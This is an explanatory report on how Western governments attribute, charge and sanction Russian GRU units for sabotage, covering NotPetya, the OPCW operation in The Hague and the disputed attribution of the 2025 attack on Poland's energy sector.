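# Indictments, sanctions and public attribution as responses to GRU sabotage

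## The GRU, its record of sabotage, and how governments have responded

The GRU is Russia's military intelligence agency, part of the General Staff of the armed forces. Besides gathering intelligence, it carries out sabotage, assassination attempts and destructive hacking in other countries. Since 2018 the United States, Britain, the European Union and their allies have responded mainly by publicly blaming the GRU for these operations, charging its officers with crimes and imposing sanctions on them. Nearly all of those officers live in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest them.

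The GRU does not carry out every Russian attack. The Federal Security Service (FSB) is a separate agency with its own hackers. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, Britain and the EU's member states blamed Centre 16, an FSB hacking centre, in July 2026 for an attack on Poland's electricity grid. The attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without power in winter.

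### Three units

Three numbered units account for most of the GRU operations that Western governments have exposed. The table draws on the UK government's *Profile* (2025), a factsheet on GRU hacking, and on SecurityWeek's *UK Sanctions Russian Hackers Tied to Assassination Attempts*, which lists the names security firms use. Each firm names a group of hackers based on the traces it leaves, often before anyone knows which unit the hackers belong to, so one unit ends up with half a dozen names.

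| Unit | Official title | Names security firms use | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26165 | 85th Main Special Service Center | APT28, Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard, Pawn Storm, Sednit, Sofacy | Espionage, and stealing documents in order to leak them |
| 74455 | Main Center for Special Technologies | Sandworm, APT44, Seashell Blizzard, Voodoo Bear, TeleBots | Destructive attacks, especially on infrastructure |
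| 29155 | 161st Specialist Training Center | Cadet Blizzard, Ember Bear, Bleeding Bear, UNC2589 (its hacking arm only) | Sabotage and assassination; hacking since at least 2020 |

Britain ties Unit 29155 to the explosions at an ammunition warehouse in Vrbětice, Czechia, in 2014 and to the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The unit added hackers later, and the UK government rates them below those of the other two units. The government describes them as mostly young recruits under experienced handlers, "ill-disciplined and haphazard" in their work. According to an allied advisory covered in Security on Screen's *NCSC and allies uncover Russian military unit carrying out cyber attacks*, known cybercriminals have helped the unit's junior officers. British officials do not know whether the unit coordinates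 its attacks with the other two.

### The attacks that drew a response

Accounts of GRU sabotage usually start in Ukraine. In December 2015 Unit 74455 disabled part of the country's electricity grid, cutting power to 230,000 people for one to six hours. A year later the unit blacked out a fifth of Kyiv for more than an hour.

In 2016 the GRU's Unit 26165 broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. The stolen documents appeared online during the presidential campaign. The operation led to some of the first American charges and sanctions against GRU officers, although it destroyed nothing.

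NotPetya, the most expensive of the attacks, followed on 27 June 2017. Unit 74455 aimed it at Ukraine's banks, energy companies and government offices. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, and it used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency to exploit a Windows flaw that many organisations had not yet fixed. Nothing confined it to Ukrainian machines, so it spread to other countries through the networks of multinational companies.

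Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment*, a critical analysis from October 2020, gives an estimate of about $10 billion for the worldwide damage from NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion: a FedEx subsidiary, a large pharmaceutical manufacturer and Heritage Valley, a hospital network in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley lost systems used for cardiology, radiology, surgery and other services for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Western governments treated NotPetya as their own concern in large part because it harmed organizations like Heritage Valley that had no part in Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

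Three more attacks by hacking belong on the list:

- Olympic Destroyer, in February 2018, disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in South Korea, from which Russian athletes had been barred from competing under their flag. Unit 74455 planted clues pointing to North Korea.
- In 2019 the same unit defaced a wide range of websites in Georgia, many of them with the picture of an exiled former president, and disrupted television broadcasts. Just Security could find no purpose in it beyond causing chaos.
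- WhisperGate, in January 2022, was a wiper, malware that destroys data or makes computers unusable. Unit 29155 used it on more than 70 Ukrainian government systems in the weeks before the full-scale invasion.

Since 2023, GRU sabotage in Europe has relied more on fire and explosives. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Jones, 2025) found that Russian attacks in Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and describes military intelligence as leading the campaign. The best documented case is the parcel plot of July 2024, in which four parcels containing incendiary devices were sent from Lithuania to addresses in Britain and Poland. One caught fire at Leipzig airport shortly before workers were due to load it onto a cargo plane, another in a warehouse in Birmingham, and a third in a truck in Poland. The fourth failed, and police seized it intact.

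Investigators also identified two parcels that had gone to the United States and Canada, and two more in Amsterdam intended for the same countries, all apparently tests. Security officials suspect a rehearsal for attacks on cargo flights to the United States, according to The Star's *Russia's GRU believed to be behind 2024 European parcel blasts* (2026), which also reports Moscow's continued denials. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, put the number of suspects at 22 in *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). It believes the group acted for Russian military intelligence. Many of the suspects were people in poor circumstances, recruited through a messaging service and often paid in cryptocurrency. Five defendants are now on trial in Vilnius and have pleaded not guilty. Investigators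 told the press that the organisers are in Russia, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026).

Other cases are less clearly linked to the GRU. According to Eurojust's *Terrorist group responsible for arson attacks across Europe taken to court* (2026), a group that burned buses in Prague and tried to burn a Lithuanian factory supplying Ukraine's army worked for an unnamed "foreign intelligence service". So figures for "Russian sabotage" cover more than the GRU, and they rest on fairly small numbers. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, counted 14 arson attacks in the year to September 2026, up from seven the year before, and 11 incidents with explosives, up from four. Sabotage overall rose 16%,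 even though Russian intelligence activity of all kinds in Europe declined. By the institute's account, unskilled proxies (criminals or vulnerable people hired online, some of whom may not know what they are carrying) are by far the largest group of operatives, while intelligence officers keep the difficult, high-priority jobs for themselves.

### What each response is, and what it does in law

A public attribution is an official statement that a particular state, agency or unit carried out an attack. It does not freeze accounts or put anyone on a wanted list. Some attributions are more precise than others, and they can become more precise over time. In May 2022 Britain and its allies blamed the WhisperGate attack on Russian military intelligence, but they did not name Unit 29155 until September 2024.

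An indictment is a set of formal criminal charges approved by a US grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the prosecutors' evidence justifies a case. Prosecutors can seek one before anyone is arrested. A grand jury in Pittsburgh approved charges against six officers of Unit 74455 on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department published them four days later, when all six men were presumably in Russia. The law presumes the defendants innocent until a court convicts them, but the charges make foreign travel riskier for them. A court can issue a warrant, and they could then be arrested in a country that extradites suspects to the United States. European prosecutors bring charges under their own national laws and more often have someone in custody, typically a hired helper. Courts in Romania and Czechia have sentenced two people in the bus and factory case to six and eight years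 in prison.

Listing, or designation, means adding a person, unit or company to a sanctions list. The decision is made by a government or, in the EU, by the Council of member states, and requires no criminal trial. The usual consequences are asset freezes and travel bans, as Koroleva (2026) reports of the EU's July 2026 package in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. An asset freeze forbids anyone within the sanctioning jurisdiction to deal with the listed party's property there or to give it funds. A travel ban bars a person from entering. Unlike a prosecutor, a sanctions authority can also target a whole military unit, as Britain did in July 2025 when it listed all three of the units above along with 18 officers. Sanctions have legal force only within the jurisdiction that imposes them, though, and a Russian officer with a Russian salary and bank account may own nothing there.

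Expulsion is the oldest of the four responses. A host state declares a diplomat *persona non grata*, an unwelcome person, and the diplomat has to leave. Diplomatic law does not require the host to give a reason or any proof. Lawyers call such a step retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Expulsion applies only to people posted to the host country, so it can reduce the number of intelligence officers working under cover in an embassy but does not affect a hacker in Moscow. Governments long dealt with each other's spies this way. Just Security notes that the United States expelled 50 Russian diplomats in 2001, after exposing the FBI agent Robert Hanssen as a Russian source, and treats the American decision to start indicting state hackers in 2014 as a break with that custom. Governments still use expulsion in hacking cases, as the Netherlands did in 2018 when it sent home four GRU officers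 it had caught near the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague.

Governments now tend to combine these tools. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. On 1 September Germany blamed Russia, summoned the ambassador, ordered the closure of the Russian consulate in Bonn and promised to propose new names for the EU's sanctions lists. The interior minister spoke of people acting for "Russian state entities" but did not specify which, according to *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Moulson, 2026). Germany could take these steps without establishing whether the GRU was responsible, but indicting individual officers would have required much more evidence.

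### What the responses are for

The usual justification for these responses is deterrence, a term that covers two ideas from Cold War strategy. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by making the attacker expect harmful consequences afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, so that it's not worth trying. Charges, sanctions and expulsions are forms of punishment. Screening air cargo for incendiary devices is a form of denial, as fixing the flaw in Windows before NotPetya arrived would have been.

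Unlike denial, which works whether or not the attacker is identified, punishment deters only if the attacker expects to be identified and to face a penalty that outweighs what the attack would gain. The penalty must also matter to whoever can call the attack off, and the standard measures don't fit this condition well. A travel ban falls on an officer, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies judges that the Kremlin probably sets the priorities of the sabotage campaign and leaves the intelligence services to run it. Britain has since aimed higher, sanctioning three of the GRU's senior leaders in July 2026. Even so, losing access to London seems unlikely to weigh much in a decision about whether to call off an attack.

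When the Justice Department announced the 2020 charges, the FBI's deputy director spoke of the ability to "impose risks and consequences" on the hackers, which amounts to punishment. Officials give other reasons too, and a measure may serve those purposes even if it deters nobody.

One purpose of public attribution is to inform victims and likely targets. When Britain imposed sanctions in July 2025, it also exposed a previously unattributed piece of Unit 26165's malware, and an official of its National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that monitoring and protective action were essential (The Record, *UK sanctions Russian cyber spies accused of facilitating murders*). This kind of attribution helps make attacks harder to carry out because the people who run networks learn what to look for.

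Another aim is to set norms by establishing, through repetition, which acts states consider out of bounds. The Australian government's *Statement of support* (2025) for the British sanctions invoked the agreed framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace and the application of international law there. The statement also showed allied unity, which officials value in itself. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's cover note to the *Profile* (2025) described that day's allied statements as the largest coalition yet behind a British action of this kind.

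A more modest aim of indictments is to limit officers' travel. An indicted officer who never leaves Russia cannot easily take part in close-access operations, in which hackers must be physically near the target. Prosecutors also cite a duty to the victims of past attacks. The US attorney in Pittsburgh, whose district includes Heritage Valley, said his office had an obligation to seek justice for them regardless of where the perpetrators live or whom they work for.

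### Sabotage and espionage

Espionage aims to take information without the owner noticing, while sabotage damages something or stops it from working, as when an attack causes a blackout or a fire on a cargo plane. Governments have reason to treat the two differently, because international law has no general ban on spying in peacetime and most of the governments that complain about Russian spies employ their own.

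Measures against the GRU have tended to address espionage and sabotage together, partly because the same units do both. Unit 26165 is mainly an espionage unit, yet in 2015 it sabotaged the French broadcaster TV5 Monde. Unit 74455, known for destructive attacks, also sent deceptive emails to French politicians to get into their accounts. A break-in for espionage looks much the same at first as one for sabotage, and the hackers can decide later whether to read the files or wipe them. American computer-crime law covers unauthorised entry as well as damage, so prosecutors can charge the theft of a password and the wrecking of a hospital system in one indictment.

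Spying can also help prepare violent attacks. Unit 26165 targeted Yulia Skripal's email in 2013, five years before Unit 29155 tried to kill her and her father. According to the UK government, Unit 26165 also carried out online reconnaissance of civilian shelters in Mariupol and Kharkiv on 15 March 2022. The next day, Russian forces struck the theatre in Mariupol, which was full of sheltering civilians. Britain cited these operations, alongside WhisperGate, when it imposed sanctions in July 2025.

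Governments have responded to sabotage and other Russian operations together from the start. In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU for both NotPetya and interference in the 2016 election in a single action. The EU package of July 2026, aimed mainly at the FSB, followed the same pattern. France's foreign minister said the hacking was meant either to capture information or to sabotage operations such as Poland's railways, according to the Associated Press' *EU targets Russian intelligence officers accused of running a yearslong cyberspying campaign* (2026).

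## Establishing who did it and deciding whether to say so

Before a government can blame, charge or sanction anyone for an attack, someone has to work out who did it. Investigators usually trace hacking in stages, from a pattern of technical evidence to a state, then to an agency and one of its units, and occasionally to identified individuals. Each stage requires different evidence, and a government can stop at any of them. It can also choose not to say publicly who was responsible, even when it knows.

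### From a pattern of traces to a name

Investigators start with the traces intruders leave behind, such as the addresses they connected from, the code of their malware, and the order in which they did things once inside. When several break-ins leave similar enough traces, analysts group them into a cluster and give it a name, such as Sandworm or APT28. Assigning an attack to a cluster means claiming that the same people probably carried out the earlier ones, without saying who those people are. Security firms do much of this work because their software runs on the victims' machines. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which help victims investigate and recover, do much of the rest.

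Analysts link hackers to a state largely by looking at what they attack and what they ignore. People who spend ten years inside the networks of Ukrainian ministries and power companies without stealing money are very likely working for Russia. Many security firms go little further than naming the country on their own authority. ESET, a Slovak company that has followed Sandworm for years, calls the group "Russia-aligned" and mentions only that others commonly attribute it to the GRU's Unit 74455.

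Traces on a victim's computer seldom show which agency the intruders work for. Naming an agency or unit requires prior knowledge of it, such as which servers it uses or who is on its staff, and intelligence services hold most of that knowledge. In October 2018 a British minister announced that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had linked several hacking groups to "known GRU technical infrastructure", according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. This attribution depends on British intelligence having already identified some equipment as the GRU's, and the minister did not explain how it had done so.

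Hacking clusters and GRU units do not always match. Britain equates APT28 with Unit 26165, but the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) names another unit, 20728, as operating the group, particularly against Ukrainian infrastructure. So an analyst cannot tell from APT28's tools alone which commander to blame.

Identifying individuals takes evidence such as passports, phone records, photographs and travel bookings. Police and intelligence services gather it, and GRU officers' carelessness sometimes makes this easier. With arson and parcel bombs, the harder task is linking the attack to an agency. Police may quickly catch the person who lit the fire, but they then have to work upward through paymasters and messaging accounts.

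Britain sometimes goes beyond the agency and also blames the political leadership. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, the NCSC assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible. Ministers then cited "the broader context" in making their own judgement that the Kremlin was responsible, which server logs could not have shown, according to the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020) uses almost the same wording but blames only the GRU.

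### Disguises

Sabotage units also try to mislead investigators. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware, the malware that criminals use to lock files and demand payment. In the Olympic Destroyer attack of 2018, the GRU pretended to be Chinese and North Korean hackers, according to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). In 2018 Britain also listed a group calling itself CyberCaliphate, which observers had taken for an affiliate of the Islamic State, among names associated with the GRU, according to Digital Watch's *UK and partners attribute series of cyber-attacks to Russia*.

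Anyone with a copy of another group's malware can imitate its code, so an analyst who relies on similarities between programs may be following a lead the attacker planted. Imitating a group's long-used network of hijacked servers is harder, because the impostor would need to know about those servers and get control of them. Analysts therefore look for several kinds of evidence that point to the same group. For the Olympic Destroyer wiper, the UK government also cited the hackers' targeting of Olympic officials, sponsors, broadcasters and a ski resort, with a range of techniques that Unit 74455 was known to use.

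### What a government weighs before it speaks

Russia need not reply when a security firm reports that Turla, a long-running espionage group, has broken into a ministry. When the EU attributed Turla to the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026, it turned the firms' label into a formal accusation against a named arm of the Russian state, according to The Next Web's *The EU has stopped sanctioning Russian hackers and started sanctioning the machine*. An official attribution also gives other governments a finding they can endorse, and it is a step towards sanctions or charges.

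But publishing evidence can expose sources and methods, meaning the informants, intercepts and techniques that produced it. The risk varies a great deal with the evidence. Publishing malware samples and server addresses does little harm once an attack is over, since the attackers must assume that investigators have found them. ESET's analysts rarely see Sandworm redeploy a wiper that it has used before or that security products already detect. Publishing intelligence about an agency can do more harm. If Britain explained how it knew that a particular server belonged to the GRU, the GRU could abandon the server, look for the leak and make its next operation harder to trace.

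Governments have tended to publish technical detail about a hacking cluster and simply assert its link to the GRU. France divides these tasks between two bodies. On 29 April 2025 its foreign ministry accused the GRU of attacks on about a dozen French organisations since 2021, and the national cybersecurity agency published a technical report on APT28 the same day. In July 2026 the agency's response team, CERT-FR (2026), again described the hackers' activity and referred readers to the French minister and the EU for the formal attribution.

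Allies can support an attribution to different degrees. When Britain and the Netherlands accused the GRU in October 2018, France expressed "full solidarity" but referred to attackers whom the United Kingdom had identified, according to the French Embassy in the UK's *Cyber attack on OPCW "serious and worrying"* (2018). France made no finding of its own. Its first public attribution to the GRU came in the statement of April 2025, which included the 2015 sabotage of the broadcaster TV5 Monde.

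Australia has gone beyond expressing solidarity, though its attributions have not always been as specific as Britain's. After taking advice from its intelligence agencies and consulting Washington and London, the Australian Government (2018) made its own judgement that "Russian state sponsored actors" were responsible for NotPetya, whereas Britain had blamed the Russian military. Australia did name the GRU as responsible for the attacks in Georgia, again after consulting partners, in *Attribution of malicious cyber activity in Georgia by Russian Military Intelligence* (Australian Government, 2020).

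A long list of signatories to an attribution is good evidence that allies agree politically, but weaker evidence of who carried out the attack, because the signatories may all be relying on one or two intelligence services. Holyrood reported that 18 agencies from 12 countries signed a technical warning about Centre 16 in July 2026, and nobody outside those agencies can tell how many had investigated independently.

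The wording of confidence matters too. The NCSC's usual formula is that it assesses "with high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible. "Almost certainly" is a probability, 95% or more on the yardstick that British analysts use, while "high confidence" describes how solid they think the evidence is. The wording hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. What changed was the name attached to it:

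| Attack | First British attribution | Whom Britain named at the time |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | February 2018 | The Russian military |
| VPNFilter, malware that infected thousands of routers, October 2017 | April 2018, with US agencies | Russian state-sponsored actors |
| BadRabbit, ransomware that hit Kyiv's metro and Odesa's airport, October 2017 | October 2018 | The GRU |
| Blackouts in Ukraine, December 2015 and December 2016 | February 2020 | Unit 74455 |
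| Websites and broadcasters in Georgia, October 2019 | February 2020 | Unit 74455 |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | October 2020 | Unit 74455 |

In February 2020 Britain also attributed NotPetya and BadRabbit to Unit 74455. Later British documents make some of the early attributions look more specific than they were. By October 2018 the government was saying that its NotPetya statement had attributed the attack to the GRU, though ministers had named only "the Russian military". The 2020 release on the Olympics says the VPNFilter alert exposed the GRU. Two years earlier, the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* had linked the same alert only to "Russian state-sponsored actors". The original statements are therefore a better source for how much Britain knew, and when.

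### The officers in The Hague

The GRU operation that was disclosed most openly targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague in April 2018. At the time the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used on the Skripals and was due to examine a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Four Russians with diplomatic passports flew into Amsterdam and parked a hired car at the Marriott hotel next to the OPCW's offices. For this close-access operation they had fitted the boot with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and hidden the antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. On 13 April, while the equipment was running, the Dutch military intelligence service stepped in and escorted them out of the country.

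The Dutch defence minister and the head of the service made the operation public at a press conference on 4 October. The ministry also put 35 pages of slides online, *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2018), which identified the four men and showed what the service had found on them. The Independent reported that one phone had been switched on beside GRU headquarters in Moscow the day before the flight. One of the hackers, Aleksei Morenets, had kept the receipt for a taxi from the street outside a GRU barracks to the airport. A camera held pictures from the team's reconnaissance of the OPCW.

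A laptop belonging to another of the hackers, Evgenii Serebriakov, was more valuable than any of this because it linked the men to earlier operations. He had been researching a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that works for the OPCW, and the team planned to go there next. The laptop had also connected to the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne in September 2016, during a conference of the World Anti-Doping Agency. APT28's malware infected the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official who attended, then spread through the official's organisation. Serebriakov had also been active in Malaysia, where the GRU was targeting the investigation into the shooting down of flight MH17.

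That laptop let investigators directly connect a named officer, his unit and a known cluster, a connection they normally have to infer. One step in the evidence was still uncertain. In the British account, somebody on the hotel's Wi-Fi "probably" planted the malware in Lausanne.

When the Netherlands exposed a Russian cyber operation against the OPCW in 2018, its defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, said, "Normally we don't reveal this type of counter-intelligence operation" (Dawn, *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, 2018). Her ministry said in a press release that exposing the officers would hamper any further attempts by them to operate internationally (reprinted by ASDNews, *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW*, 2018). Bijleveld also wanted to send Moscow an "unambiguous message".

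Going public had few drawbacks in this case, too. The GRU had known since April what its officers had left behind, so it learned little about Dutch capabilities from the slides. On the more sensitive question of how the Dutch had come to be watching that car park, the ministry only credited support from the civilian intelligence service and British counterparts. Part of the story would probably have come out anyway. In August the US Justice Department had asked Dutch prosecutors for help with a criminal investigation, and they supplied information based on an official report by the military service. Washington announced its charges on the day of the press conference.

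Britain timed its disclosure to match the Dutch one. That morning it published 12 names that the NCSC associated with the GRU, including Fancy Bear, Sandworm and CyberCaliphate, and blamed the agency for four attacks it had not previously attributed. At one o'clock, after the statement in The Hague, it added four more attacks, including attempts on the Foreign Office and a British defence laboratory. It cited the NCSC's assessment for all of these but released no documents. The United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand also issued statements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the Dutch evidence as "big fantasies", DutchNews.nl (2018) reported.

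### The attack on Poland's energy system

The Polish case shows how the same process can go when no one catches an officer. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, compared the attacks to deliberate arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating power. At the plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a wiper that ESET named DynoWiper.

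Governments have called the attack a failure, which is broadly right, but the hackers did destroy control equipment at the farms. They also got into a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people and stopped its steam turbine. The operators restarted it before customers noticed, and at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The investigation took more than three months, and the public learned the details only from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The British figure of 500,000 people who might have lost electricity does not fit well with the technical findings. CERT Polska gives a similar number for the large plant's heat customers, and it calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid.

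Three accounts of who carried out the cyberattack on Poland's energy grid appeared within weeks. In January Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, suggested that Russian intelligence services might have been involved but offered no hard evidence, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. On 23 January ESET (2026) announced that the attack was "the work of" Sandworm, which would make the GRU responsible, although the researchers it quoted had only "medium confidence". A week later CERT Polska pointed to a different cluster, known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Its report did not name an agency, but Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* explains that the FBI had connected the cluster to the FSB's Centre 16 in August 2025. Dragos, a firm that specialises in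 industrial systems, had also pointed away from that cluster with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

ESET and CERT Polska examined different parts of the operation. ESET's software was running on the machines where the hackers tried to run DynoWiper, so the company had the malware. It found that DynoWiper worked much like ZOV, a wiper it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skipped certain folders and treated large and small files differently. The hackers had also spread DynoWiper through the network with a technique that Sandworm favours. ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, had spied on Polish ones before, and was the only recently active group it knew of that had used wipers in the EU.

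In a fuller analysis published after the Polish report, ESET still attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence and set out the weaknesses of its case. One was that Sandworm had usually concealed its role in Poland, either by spying quietly or by disguising destructive attacks as ransomware. ESET had also not seen how the intruders first got in, and its attribution covered only the wiper. It said another group might have done the preparatory work, as one had for Sandworm in Ukraine that year.

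CERT Polska relied mainly on the infrastructure the hackers had used. It traced their connections to hijacked servers and Cisco routers, used commercial data on internet traffic to find similar devices, and compared the pattern with what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra. The match covered the first access, the theft of data and the connections through which the hackers deployed the wiper. The Polish analysts also saw a likeness between DynoWiper and Sandworm's tools but thought it too slight to count. A second wiper, used on the manufacturing company, did not help anyone identify the attackers, because a language model had probably written much of it and it had no distinctive features.

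On the published evidence, CERT Polska has the better case. Infrastructure is harder to borrow than a programming idea, and the overlap extends to the wiper's delivery, which makes it less likely that one agency gained access and another carried out the attack. But the Polish analysts wrote that they could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. In July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states named Centre 16 without reservation. The UK government published no evidence with the accusation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the allies had ruled out a role for the GRU or had simply considered the FSB's role sufficient grounds for the accusation.

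In January, it would have been easy to blame the wrong group. Sandworm had caused two blackouts in Ukraine, and a respected company had attributed this attack to it. But reasoning from a group's record always leads to the group already known for such attacks, so analysts who rely on it will miss the first time someone else carries one out. CERT Polska noted that nobody had publicly described destructive activity by Static Tundra before.

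If the July finding is correct, a government that had rushed to sanction officers of Unit 74455 for the attack would have punished people who had nothing to do with it. Centre 16 would have learned that it could attack a power plant and leave the GRU to take the blame, and power companies would have looked for the wrong group's methods. The Russian government routinely denies such accusations, and this time its denial of GRU involvement would have been true. A later correction would have made the next attribution harder to believe.

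None of the rival answers cast doubt on Russia's involvement. A government that wanted to respond in January could have blamed the Russian state without naming an agency, as Germany did after the Leipzig drone incident. It could then have delayed any sanctions listings or charges until it knew which agency was responsible.

### Whether an attribution needs published proof

Governments can reasonably defend making accusations without showing their evidence. No treaty requires a state to publish proof before blaming another. An attribution is a political statement, and nobody goes to prison because of it. The allies whose support matters most can see classified material in private, and the GRU already knows what it did. Publishing more would help the GRU hide its next operation and would be unlikely to draw an admission from Moscow, which made none after the Dutch published photographs and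 receipts.

This works well enough if the audience is Moscow and a few close allies. But attributions also reach governments outside the alliance, voters, and the engineers who have to decide which warnings to act on, and none of them can see the classified file. UN member states, including Russia, have endorsed the principle that such accusations should be substantiated, though the text does not require them to do so in public. Britain asks these audiences to rely on its record, but that record is only a reason to trust it if people have some way to find the errors in it.

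The Polish dispute strengthens that objection. Two competent teams examined the same attack and reached different conclusions. Because both had published their work, each could see what the other had relied on, and ESET could then narrow its claim to the wiper. Outsiders cannot correct a secret assessment in this way, however carefully it was prepared.

A government can answer much of the objection without exposing an informant. It can publish the technical findings, give separate confidence levels for the state, the agency and the unit, and say which of those conclusions depend on secret intelligence. Anyone can now check the server addresses and malware from the Polish attack, but the public has only the word of the FBI, and of the governments that repeated it, that the hackers were Centre 16.

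## Charging GRU officers and their helpers

American prosecutors have published more about the GRU's hackers than any other Western officials. In four indictments between 2018 and 2024, they charged 26 of the agency's officers, giving their names, many of their ranks and sometimes the minute at which they acted. As far as is publicly known, no country has arrested any of them. The people who do appear in court are mostly civilians who allegedly helped the GRU or did small jobs for it in Europe.

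### How prosecutors build an American case

FBI investigations of GRU hackers depend heavily on private companies, because the hackers rent servers and open email accounts much as anyone else does. When they broke into the Democratic Party's networks in 2016, their malware sent data to a leased server in Arizona and they moved stolen files to another in Illinois, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho*. American courts can order companies in the United States to hand over their records, but prosecutors need help from other governments to get evidence held abroad. After the charges of October 2020, the Department of Justice thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, along with Britain's intelligence services and the authorities in Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea and New Zealand.

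Prosecutors also need a link to the district where they bring the case, even if most of the victims are elsewhere, as they were in three cases against GRU hackers. In 2018 the link to Pittsburgh was Westinghouse, a nuclear company outside the city whose staff the GRU had tried to trick into revealing their passwords. In 2020 it was Heritage Valley, the hospital network that NotPetya had disabled. Prosecutors brought a 2024 case in Maryland, where the hackers had probed a federal agency's computers.

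The evidence then goes to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who meet in secret without a judge or defence lawyer present. Twelve must find probable cause, a far lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed at trial. The Justice Department sets a stricter standard for its prosecutors, who should bring charges only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. A prosecutor therefore has to plan on having evidence to show a jury, while an intelligence agency can base an attribution on an intercept it will never disclose.

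A court can keep an indictment under seal, or secret, from defendants who might stop travelling if they knew about it. Publishing the charges gives up most of that advantage. The department has usually published charges against GRU officers within days. The grand jury approved the case about anti-doping agencies on 3 October 2018, and the department announced it the next day. It waited longer with Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian accused of helping GRU-backed activists. The court unsealed her indictments on 9 December 2025, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025), and by then she was already in the United States.

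Once the charges are public, the FBI can issue wanted notices, such as the U.S. Department of Justice's *GRU Hacking to Undermine Anti-Doping Efforts* (2018) for the seven officers in the anti-doping case. The State Department can add a reward, and since July 2021 it has offered up to $10 million for information on people who hack American critical infrastructure for a foreign government. In 2024 it offered a combined $60 million for information on six people accused over WhisperGate, according to The Moscow Times' *US Charges 5 Russian Military Officers Over Ukraine Cyberattacks* (2024). Few people outside Russia would know where a GRU officer is, so the offer is presumably aimed at the officers' colleagues and the criminals who work with them.

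### What the charges require

Most of the charges rest on a few federal statutes. The table shows how prosecutors used them in October 2020. It draws on the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of six Unit 74455 officers, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), and on the sentences listed in the department's announcement.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | What it rested on in 2020 | Maximum sentence |
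|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a protected computer | The defendant knowingly sent a program or command and so intentionally caused damage without authorisation. For the higher penalty, also a consequence such as $5,000 in losses, harm to medical care or damage to ten computers | NotPetya at Heritage Valley | 10 years |
| Conspiracy to commit computer fraud | An agreement to commit the crime, and at least one act by a member to further it | All the attacks from 2015 to 2019 | 5 years |
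| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property by deception, using an electronic message across state or national borders | Two transmissions of NotPetya to Heritage Valley, a minute apart | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | Knowing use of a real person's identifying details, without authority, during certain other felonies | Passwords stolen from employees of an IT contractor to the Winter Olympics | 2 years, mandatory |

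A "protected computer" is almost any machine connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications. Prosecutors also charged the officers with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They alleged that the officers had registered web domains under false names, which raises that maximum to 27 years.

Conspiracy is the most useful of these charges because prosecutors don't have to prove who typed which command. The acts that further the plan don't have to be crimes themselves. The July 2018 indictment, for example, lists an officer looking up Hillary Clinton and the Democratic Party on the open internet. A conspiracy charge can also cover attacks on foreigners that aren't charged separately. The 2020 indictment includes the blackouts in Ukraine and the defaced websites in Georgia only as parts of the conspiracies.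 Its separate fraud and damage counts all concern one American hospital network.

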